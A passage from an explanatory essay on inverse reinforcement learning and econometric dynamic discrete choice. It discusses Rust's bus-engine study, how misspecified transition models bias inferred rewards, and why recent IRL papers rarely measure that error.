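The state is the mileage since the last engine replacement, divided into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. Running costs rise with mileage. Replacing the engine has a fixed cost and resets the mileage to zero. The transition model gives the probability that a bus's mileage rises by zero, one or two intervals in a month.

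Zurcher replaced engines at about 82,000 to 387,000 miles, so no fixed mileage threshold can explain his decisions. Rust considered adding random errors to the best rule inconsistent, because it would mean assuming both that Zurcher optimises and that he randomly fails to. The taste shocks instead represent things that Zurcher knew and Rust did not, such as a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly or a lack of space in the workshop.

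Rust estimated the model in three stages:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the odometer readings alone. For the newer buses, the probabilities of moving up by zero, one and two intervals were 30.1, 68.8 and 1.1 percent.
2. Keep these probabilities fixed and find the costs that make Zurcher's choices most likely. For each trial set of costs, an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation, and an outer loop then adjusts the costs. Rust called this the nested fixed point algorithm.
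3. Starting from these estimates, maximise the joint likelihood of the choices and the mileages.

The third stage has the same structure as the joint likelihood that Herman and colleagues tested in 2016. Both use a single transition model for the expert's beliefs and the real outcomes.

Choices reveal costs only relative to the size of the shocks, so Rust used the company's accounts to convert the estimates to dollars. Monthly running costs rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses and by $1.70 on the older ones. The faster increase would explain why Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines about 57,600 miles earlier, even though each replacement cost about 25 percent more.

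Running costs include the expected cost of a breakdown, which is its probability multiplied by its cost, including lost goodwill among passengers. Rust had no data on breakdowns, so he could not separate the probability from the cost, just as a learner cannot separate the ditch's probability from its penalty. The transition model covers only mileage, so the probability of a breakdown is part of the inferred cost. If Zurcher overestimated that probability, the estimated running costs would be higher.

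### How first-stage errors affect the standard errors

Rust warned that the second-stage standard errors might be wrong, because they treat the estimated transition probabilities as the true ones. But the joint third stage gave nearly identical estimates and standard errors. The estimated errors in the mileage probabilities were almost uncorrelated with those in the costs.

The amount of data probably helped by keeping errors in the first stage small compared with those in the second. Rust had 8,156 monthly observations of mileage but only 60 engine replacements. For the newer buses, the first-stage standard error for the most common mileage step was about 1 percent of the estimate. In the second stage, it was about 22 percent for the replacement cost and 37 percent for the rate at which running costs rise.

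In the shortcut example, most of the uncertainty comes from the first stage, estimating the risk q. Suppose the analyst has 1,000 trips, of which 731 took the shortcut. If q were known to be 0.1, the standard error of the inferred penalty would be 0.71. But the analyst has to estimate q from accidents on those 731 trips, and the error in that estimate alone would give a standard error of 2.22. The combined standard error is 2.33. An analyst who ignored the error in q would report a 95 percent interval of 18.6 to 21.4 for the penalty, when the correct one is 15.4 to 24.6.

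Later methods avoid solving the planning problem for every trial set of costs. Hotz and Miller's 1993 method estimates the policy directly from the observed choices and uses it to calculate future values. This is faster, but errors in the estimated policy make the cost estimates less precise. Aguirregabiria and Mira reduced this problem in 2002, using the fact that a small change to an optimal policy barely affects its value. According to *Efficient and Convergent Sequential Pseudo-Likelihood Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games* (2019), even one round of their method is as precise in large samples as maximising the likelihood of the choices. But that likelihood uses transition probabilities from an earlier stage, so Rust's warning applies to it too.

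### Do people believe the estimated probabilities?

The bus study assumes that Zurcher's expectations about mileage match the frequencies in the odometer data. Rust defends this assumption by pointing to Zurcher's more than 20 years of experience and his professional incentive to decide well. This seems reasonable for mileage, which Zurcher could read off the odometers.

Rust also tested the transition model's assumption that a bus's mileage in one month does not depend on its mileage the month before. Regressions on the exact readings showed that it did. The effect was not significant at the 1 percent level when Rust rounded the readings to 5,000-mile intervals, so he kept the simpler model. The study does not report how a richer mileage model would have changed the inferred costs.

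Rawat and Rust write that rational expectations may be a dubious assumption. Besides the evidence from tennis, they cite laboratory experiments in which people made poor decisions because their beliefs departed from Bayes' rule. Estimating the transition probabilities more flexibly does not solve this problem, since even a perfect estimate describes what happens rather than what people expect.

Standard errors do not reflect this problem either. If a driver with a penalty of 10 believes the risk is 0.2 when it is really 0.1, an analyst who assumes the driver knows the true risk infers a penalty of 20. Data from more trips would only narrow the confidence interval around this wrong estimate.

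The bus study shows how a different assumption about the future can distort an inferred reward. Rust estimated the model with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 and again with a factor of 0, which treats Zurcher as ignoring the future. For the newer buses, the coefficient for how fast running costs increase with mileage rose from 4.8 to 109.9. With the discount factor at 0, only a very large difference in current running costs can explain why anyone would pay for a new engine.

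How well the data can distinguish the two discount factors depends on the flexibility of the cost function. The table gives the log-likelihood of the choices for the newer buses:

| How running costs depend on mileage | Discount factor 0.9999 | Discount factor 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −132.39 | −134.75 |
| Cubic curve | −131.06 | −131.18 |
| A separate cost for each mileage interval | −110.83 | −110.83 |

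With a separate cost for each interval, both discount factors fit equally well. This is the same absorption as in the gravel example, except that the data are real and the error is in the discount factor rather than the transition model.

With linear costs, Rust rejected a discount factor of 0, with p-values of 0.029 for the newer buses and 0.053 for the older ones. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* later corrected discrepancies in the data processing, which changed the estimates modestly but left the p-values essentially the same.

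The two versions also predict different behaviour at other prices. Both predict that the company would buy the same number of engines at the actual price, but the version with a discount factor of 0 predicts more purchases at low prices and fewer at high ones. Prices had hardly varied, so past purchases could not show which prediction was better.

### The logarithm of the policy as a reward

One reward explains any softmax expert without a transition model. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use the logarithm of the observed policy, log π(a|s). To see why it works, suppose that every future state has a value of zero. Then Q(s,a) is just log π(a|s), and the value of the current state is

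V(s) = log Σ exp(log π(a|s)) = log Σ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0

so the assumption of zero values is consistent. The transition probabilities only multiply zeros and therefore have no effect. At the junction, this reward is the advantage from adversarial inference, −0.31 for the shortcut and −1.31 for the safe road. It is 0 in the ditch, where the driver has no choice to make.

Every other reward that explains the same behaviour has the form

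r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + c(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) c(s')

for some function c, and every such reward explains the behaviour. This is potential-based shaping again, starting from a reward that the analyst can estimate from choices alone. The function c turns out to be the soft value of each state under the new reward. For the driver's true reward, c is −1.69 at the junction, −20 in the ditch and 0 at home. The formula then gives −0.31 − 1.69 + 0.1 × 20 = 0 for the shortcut and −1.31 − 1.69 = −3 for the safe road, as it should.

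The transition model matters once the analyst wants an explanation other than log π. With an assumed risk of 0.05 and the same c, the formula gives the shortcut a reward of −1 instead of 0. To keep that reward at 0, the analyst would have to double the ditch penalty, setting c there to −40.

Some questions have the same answer under all these rewards. Under the original dynamics and discount factor, c adds the same amount to the total of every policy that starts in the same place, so the difference between two policies does not depend on c. For example, closing the safe road changes the average log-policy reward from −0.58 to −0.31, and this gain of 0.27 is the same as under the true reward, again without the taste shocks. In larger problems, the analyst still needs the transition probabilities to calculate how often each policy reaches each state.

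The comparison fails when the dynamics change, because the log-policy reward favours the shortcut by 1 even in the rain.

To identify the reward itself, the analyst has to fix one quantity in every state. van der Laan and colleagues fix the average reward under a chosen reference policy. Assuming a known reward for one "anchor" action is a special case of this. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions for a new environment.

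### Correcting for errors in the policy and the transitions

In large problems, analysts estimate the policy and the transition probabilities with flexible machine-learning methods. These methods smooth over similar cases, which makes the estimates more stable but also biases them. If the analyst simply plugs these estimates into a formula for a reward or a policy's value, the result is also biased, and the usual confidence intervals are wrong.

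van der Laan and colleagues add two corrections to the plug-in estimate. For the policy, they compare each recorded choice with the probabilities that the estimated policy gave it. For the transitions, they compare each recorded next state with what the estimated model predicted. Both comparisons are weighted by how strongly the final answer depends on the probability in question, and their averages are added to the estimate. If the estimated probabilities are right, the differences average out to zero. The analyst fits the models on one part of the data and calculates the corrections on another.

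Suppose the analyst knows that the safe road has a reward of −3 and the ditch a reward of −20, and wants the reward for taking the shortcut. This equals the log-odds of taking the shortcut, minus 3, plus 20q, where q is the probability that the shortcut ends in the ditch. The true value is 0. A model that averages over similar roads estimates that drivers take the shortcut on 70 percent of trips and that q is 0.08, which gives a reward of 0.85 − 3 + 1.6 = −0.55. In a large set of new records, drivers take the shortcut on 73.1 percent of trips, and 10 percent of those end in the ditch. The policy correction adds 0.15 and the transition correction adds 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, which brings the estimate to about −0.005.

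The small remaining error comes from the curvature of the logarithm. In general, the corrections leave only squares and products of the original errors, which shrink much faster than the errors themselves as the data grow, so the standard confidence intervals are valid with enough data.

The simulations used an environment with two continuous state variables and four actions. Each row of the table summarises 300 repetitions. The first two rows concern the value of a fixed policy, and the last two the value of a policy that the agent would adopt in a changed choice situation. The typical error is the root-mean-square error:

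| Policy | Trajectories | Bias, plug-in | Bias, corrected | Typical error, plug-in | Typical error, corrected | 95% intervals that contain the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2,500 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.120 | 0.118 | 93.7% |
| Fixed | 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 0.095 | 0.051 | 97.0% |
| Adapted | 2,500 | 0.115 | −0.028 | 0.130 | 0.072 | 90.0% |
| Adapted | 10,000 | 0.064 | −0.009 | 0.070 | 0.030 | 94.3% |

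For the fixed policy, the correction helped little in the smaller sample but roughly halved the typical error in the larger one. These results concern the values of policies, not the accuracy of the reward. They also do not separate the bias caused by the transitions from the bias caused by the policy.

The team also reanalysed two older economic datasets. One covers 731 episodes of illness among employed Americans, who decided each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. The team estimated what would happen if people could not see a doctor during the first three days. The table shows how the results depend on the assumed daily discount factor. The rewards are for the first day of illness, relative to working without seeing a doctor:

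| Estimate | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in value from the restriction | 0.383 | 0.379 | 0.409 |
| Reward for staying home without seeing a doctor | 0.176 | 0.459 | 0.859 |
| Reward for staying home and seeing a doctor | −1.562 | −1.087 | −0.403 |

The effect of the restriction hardly depends on the discount factor, but the inferred rewards depend on it heavily. An analyst can therefore be much more confident when comparing policies than when inferring what patients care about.

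Patients would have no reason to welcome the restriction, because people who always choose their best option cannot gain from losing one. The change in value comes out positive because the calculation leaves out the taste shocks, as in the example of the closed road.

In the second dataset, on contraceptive choices by 2,104 couples, removing the option of sterilisation had almost no estimated effect on births. The model predicted that most of the people affected would switch to temporary contraception.

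The corrections deal with errors in estimating the real transition probabilities, but they still assume that the expert believes those probabilities. If the driver thinks the risk is 0.2, the correct reward for the shortcut is 2, because only liking the shortcut would explain why the driver takes it so often. The corrected estimate would still approach 0 as the data grew.

### What each field wants from a reward

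Rawat and Rust trace many of the differences between the two fields to their aims. Economists mainly want to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars at one of the world's highest rates, which has varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. So in 2022 Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences and simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

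A government cannot easily undo a bad tax reform, so it makes sense for economists to spend effort on standard errors and defending their assumptions. They tend to use rewards with a few interpretable parameters and solve the planning problem exactly. Their models can also pass demanding tests. In a 2006 study cited by Rawat and Rust, Todd and Wolpin fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change.

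Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually want a machine that behaves well in tasks where nobody knows how to write down the reward. They can often test the behaviour directly, and would have little use for a standard error on each of the 360 million parameters in Google's route model. Their methods also handle problems too large for the economists' exact calculations, where the work in each step of the standard solver grows with the cube of the number of states. But Rawat and Rust warn that a self-driving car whose reward does not separate preferences from dynamics might drive well in the city and fail in the countryside.

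Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 method by Adusumilli and Eckardt that borrows temporal-difference learning from reinforcement learning and uses the recorded transitions directly, without modeling their probabilities. It is less precise than full maximum likelihood when the analyst knows the right form for the transition probabilities. But maximum likelihood becomes less precise as the transition model gains parameters, and eventually does worse than the temporal-difference method.

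Some recent work combines the two traditions. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to study readers of serialised fiction, with neural networks that take the text of each chapter as input. To identify the reward, they followed economics in assuming that a reader who stops reading receives a payoff of zero.

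## Why most papers do not measure the error

In 1987, Rust checked whether errors in the estimated mileage probabilities affected the costs he inferred for Zurcher's buses. Papers on inverse reinforcement learning rarely include a similar check, although researchers have known about the problem for almost twenty years.

### The record since 2007

Ramachandran and Amir ended their 2007 paper with two open questions, one of which was how robust the inferred reward or policy would be if the expert and the learner had different transition functions. In 2016, Herman and colleagues credited that paper with pointing out the problem, but wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had yet studied how robust inverse reinforcement learning is to a wrong transition model.

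That claim was slightly too strong even then. Boularias and colleagues had shown in 2011 that an estimated model could ruin the reward a maximum-entropy learner infers. In 2020, Viano and colleagues cited four papers in which mismatched dynamics had made a learner perform worse, and they added a bound on the loss.

Theorists have since studied the reward itself. Metelli and colleagues bounded the error in the feasible reward set in 2021, and Skalse and Abate concluded in 2024 that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour that linearly independent transition laws are not enough for a reward learned from finite data in several environments to transfer. The error in the reward also depends on how far apart those laws are, measured by the angles between them.

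Some researchers have studied how a wrong dynamics model affects the inferred reward, but experiments that vary the learner's model mostly report how well its policy performs. Viano and colleagues did this in their gridworlds, as did Zhan and colleagues when they changed the size of the network that learned the dynamics. It may still be true that papers proposing or applying a method rarely measure the effect on the reward.

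### Ten papers from 2025 and 2026

The ten papers compared here came from searches for recent work on maximum-entropy, Bayesian and related methods. The sample is small and not random, and the searches could easily have missed papers mainly about wrong dynamics. The sample is therefore some evidence of what is usual, but there may be exceptions.

Earlier sections covered six of the ten papers. The other four show how differently the transition model can appear in the formulas. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for the reward that makes the recorded actions most likely. Its objective contains action probabilities but no transition probabilities. The dynamics still matter because people choose actions based on what they expect to happen. For example, a fraudster may keep payments small because they want little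 money or because they expect the bank to block large payments.

The objective in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) has no transition term either. It compares the expert's average reward with the learner's, and the dynamics enter when reinforcement learning trains the learner's policy. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats each reward as a random quantity. Its environment includes a transition model, which affects how often a policy visits each state and action.

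*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) writes out the transition probabilities as factors in the probability of a path. It assumes an expert who maximises reward plus entropy but uses the 2008 path formula, which fits such an expert only if the dynamics are deterministic.

In the table, a dash marks a paper compared only on how it formulates the problem:

| Paper | The learner's transition model | Does a main result vary the model's error? |
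|---|---|---|
| *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Given | No |
| Bajgar and colleagues (QVIRL) | Given in gridworlds, sampled next states elsewhere | No |
| Villin and colleagues | Given exactly for every environment | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Given | No |
| van der Laan and colleagues | Estimated from data | Only through the sample size |
| *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* | Given | – |
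| *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* | Part of the path probability | – |
| *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Part of the environment's definition | – |
| *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Absent from the objective | – |
| *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* | Absent from the objective | – |

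None of the first five papers deliberately gives the learner a wrong transition model in its main results and then measures the error in the inferred reward. Van der Laan and colleagues come closest, because their estimated probabilities improve as the sample grows, but they report policy values, not the error in the reward.

*Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes a reward based on the distance, in a curved space, between a state's features and a learned point. Like Levine and colleagues, it tests transfer by moving the objects in objectworld and keeps the share of random actions at 30 percent. With very little extra work, the same experiment could have measured the effect of a wrong model by having the learner assume 20 or 40 percent instead.

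At least one paper outside the sample is an exception. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, also from 2026, bounds how much a wrong model can change the reward weights, though its learner uses trajectory comparisons instead of demonstrations.

### Possible reasons for the omission

Papers rarely explain why they did not run an experiment, so most of the possible reasons are inferences from what researchers do.

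One possible reason most papers do not measure the error is that the problem's definition has included the dynamics model from the start, so researchers may not think of the model as something to test. This may not be the main reason, because researchers do test other parts of the set-up, for example by using experts that do not follow the softmax rule. If it were, papers with a looser definition should test the model more often. Bajgar and colleagues allow for an unknown transition function in their definition, but the main QVIRL results do not vary the model's error.

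Benchmarks make it easy to avoid measuring the error. The program that generates demonstrations in a gridworld already contains the correct transition probabilities, so passing them to the learner takes no work. Changing them first would take almost no work either, as Viano and colleagues showed with objectworld, so the convenience of benchmarks does not explain why so few researchers choose to measure the error.

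If benchmarks were the main reason, studies of real behaviour would examine the error more often, because researchers are not given a correct model of people's surroundings. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes such a study, of visitors to a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. The team divided the floor into cells 0.3 metres wide and inferred a reward from 18 recorded paths, using the visitor's position and the distances to 13 exhibits as features. One of the hyperbolic models predicted the visitors' positions best on four held-out paths, using 15 parameters, while a neural network used 1,601.

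The main results do not test the assumed model of movement. If a crowd often blocked the way to an exhibit, a model without crowds would tend to make the detours look like a lack of interest in the exhibit. This is only one study, but it suggests that using real data does not by itself lead researchers to check the dynamics.

Researchers tend to treat the transition model as a separate problem, to be solved before reward inference begins. Rawat and Rust write that, with enough data, the analyst can estimate the transition probabilities and then treat them as known when asking whether the reward is identified. ValueWalk, by Bajgar and colleagues, leaves joint estimation of the transition model and the reward to an appendix. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), covers the modelling of robot dynamics in its first chapter and imitation learning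 in its last part.

Splitting the work this way is convenient, but the usual scores for prediction can miss the errors that matter for the reward. In the shortcut example, a model with a risk of 0.05 and one with a risk of 0.1 both predict that the car will get home, and both are right on 90 percent of shortcut trips. But the first model leads to an inferred penalty of 40 instead of 20. Roboticists may also be used to tolerating small model errors, because feedback lets a robot correct its movements as it goes. Gammelli and colleagues list model mismatch among the problems that feedback control handles. An inferred reward gets no such correction unless someone checks it. Still, a separate first stage does not have to lead to this omission. Economists also estimate transitions first, and Rust checked how the errors carried over.

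Reward ambiguity may also have discouraged measurement. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so a large distance between the inferred reward and the true one may be harmless. Ramachandran and Amir nonetheless reported such a distance in 2007, and researchers have had better measures since 2021, when Metelli and colleagues compared whole feasible sets. If the lack of a measure had been the main obstacle, tests should have become common after that. There is no sign of this in the recent sample, but five papers are too few to be sure, and new measures take time to spread.

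The choice of score seems a more important reason. When a researcher tests the model and the reward together in the training environment, their errors can cancel, so a wrong model causes no visible failure. Boularias and colleagues prevented this by planning with the true transition probabilities after inferring the reward, and the maximum-entropy learner clearly failed. This explanation would be weaker if papers that plan with a corrected model omitted the test as often as other papers do. The work of Villin and colleagues is a partial counterexample. They tested rewards under 1,000 new sets of dynamics, but their learner always had the exact probabilities.

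Finally, sampling methods may have made the question look obsolete. Rawat and Rust quote a 2022 survey saying that the transition function may be "difficult or impossible to estimate", and they present model-free methods as a way to avoid estimating it. When the formulas contain no transition probabilities, there is no obvious number to change. But Rawat and Rust also note that most successful applications of reinforcement learning still use a model to simulate outcomes, even if the learning algorithm is model-free, so the possible error is then in the simulator.

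Methods that use only recorded transitions have a different limitation. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 result by Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain that matching how often the expert visits each state and action does not determine Q-values for states and actions the expert never visits. But the use of recorded transitions cannot explain why papers with an explicit transition model, such as *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also leave out the test.

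### When the assumption is harmless

Leaving out the test is often reasonable. If a paper compares two kinds of reward function, giving every method the same correct dynamics ensures that any difference in the results comes from the methods. But the methods may rank differently with a wrong model. A more flexible reward can absorb more of the model's error, as the gravel shortcut showed, so the method that does best with correct dynamics could transfer worst with incorrect ones.

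Assuming known dynamics is also safer when each action has only one possible outcome. Rawat and Rust attribute the success of a study of taxi routes in Shanghai partly to the deterministic transitions of road networks, and partly to the study's aim, which was to match observed routes rather than predict behaviour in a changed environment. If the map is correct and the road network stays the same, the assumed dynamics contain little error to measure.

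But a deterministic model of the dynamics can still be wrong, as Google Maps was about the gate in Nottingham and the posts in Spokane. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* gives a small controlled example. Two simulated experts cross a grid, one preferring grass and the other rocks, and neither can enter the water. The learner has to infer the experts' preferences and the forbidden cells from 20 unlabelled paths. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also marked several ordinary cells that neither expert had visited.

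Those forbidden cells are part of the dynamics, because no action can lead into them. The learner wrongly marked cells as forbidden when the experts simply had no reason to enter them. The paper attributes these false constraints to the limited coverage of the data. A robot that relied on these constraints would avoid useful routes, even though every permitted move in the grid has a deterministic outcome.

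Knowing the rules of a task may not be enough to know its dynamics. The rules of chess determine the board after a player's own move, but the position at that player's next turn depends on the opponent. Rawat and Rust therefore count the transition probabilities in chess as unknown. To infer a player's goals, an observer needs a model of the opponent the player expected, as well as the rules.

A small model error is generally harmless if it barely changes the value of the actions being compared. At the junction, an error of 0.001 in the risk changes the shortcut's value by only 0.02 when the penalty is 20, but by 2 when the penalty is 2,000, which is enough to reverse the driver's choice in many cases. Given a plausible range for the values of the outcomes, a researcher who wants to defend the assumption can do this calculation without a new experiment.

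### What a paper would have to report

In a simulation, the researcher knows the true reward and the true dynamics, so measuring the error is fairly simple. A useful report would include:

1. The true transition model, the learner's model and the distance between them, with separate figures for actions that the expert takes and actions that it avoids. For rare outcomes, the ratio of the probabilities is more informative than the difference.
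2. The dynamics that the expert believed in when choosing.
3. Results for the same demonstrations under several sizes and directions of model error, including no error.
4. The error in the inferred reward.
5. The true reward earned by a planner that combines the inferred reward with the correct model, in the original environment and in new ones.

The shortcut example shows why a single policy score is not enough. The table gives the average true reward lost per trip on the original road, where the true risk is 0.1 and the true penalty is 20:

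| Assumed risk | Inferred penalty | Loss with true penalty and assumed risk | Loss with inferred penalty and assumed risk | Loss with inferred penalty and correct risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Testing the learner's reward with the learner's own model gives the fourth column, which is zero in every row. Correcting the risk reveals the problem when the learner assumed 0.05, but not when it assumed 0.2. The paper therefore has to report the error in the penalty as well, or test the reward on enough different roads for the error to affect a choice.

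For rewards with many parameters, researchers can use a distance that ignores harmless differences, such as the one Skalse and Abate use. They can also compare predicted and actual behaviour under new dynamics, which does not require the reward to be unique. With a Bayesian method, they can also check how well the intervals hold up when the dynamics are wrong. For example, Bajgar and colleagues could repeat the QVIRL gridworld experiment with increasingly wrong transition probabilities to show how quickly the 90 percent intervals stop containing the true rewards.

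This test would also matter for QVIRL's cautious policies, which are chosen to do well in the worst 10 percent of cases under the posterior. In the gridworlds, that posterior covers uncertainty about the reward but not the dynamics. If the transition model is wrong, the policy may be cautious about the wrong states.

With data from real people, the researcher knows neither the true reward nor the true dynamics, but can still test how sensitive the result is to the assumed dynamics by inferring the reward again under several plausible transition models and reporting how much it changes. Suppose the records contain 200 trips on the shortcut and 20 accidents. The approximate 95 percent interval for the accident risk is then 0.058 to 0.142. For a driver whose log-odds are known to be 1, the inferred penalty is 34 at the lower end and 14 at the upper end. The museum study could similarly vary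 how often a visitor's intended step fails, and the fraud study how likely the bank is to block a payment. If the inferred preferences stayed much the same, readers would have good reason to trust them despite the uncertain model.
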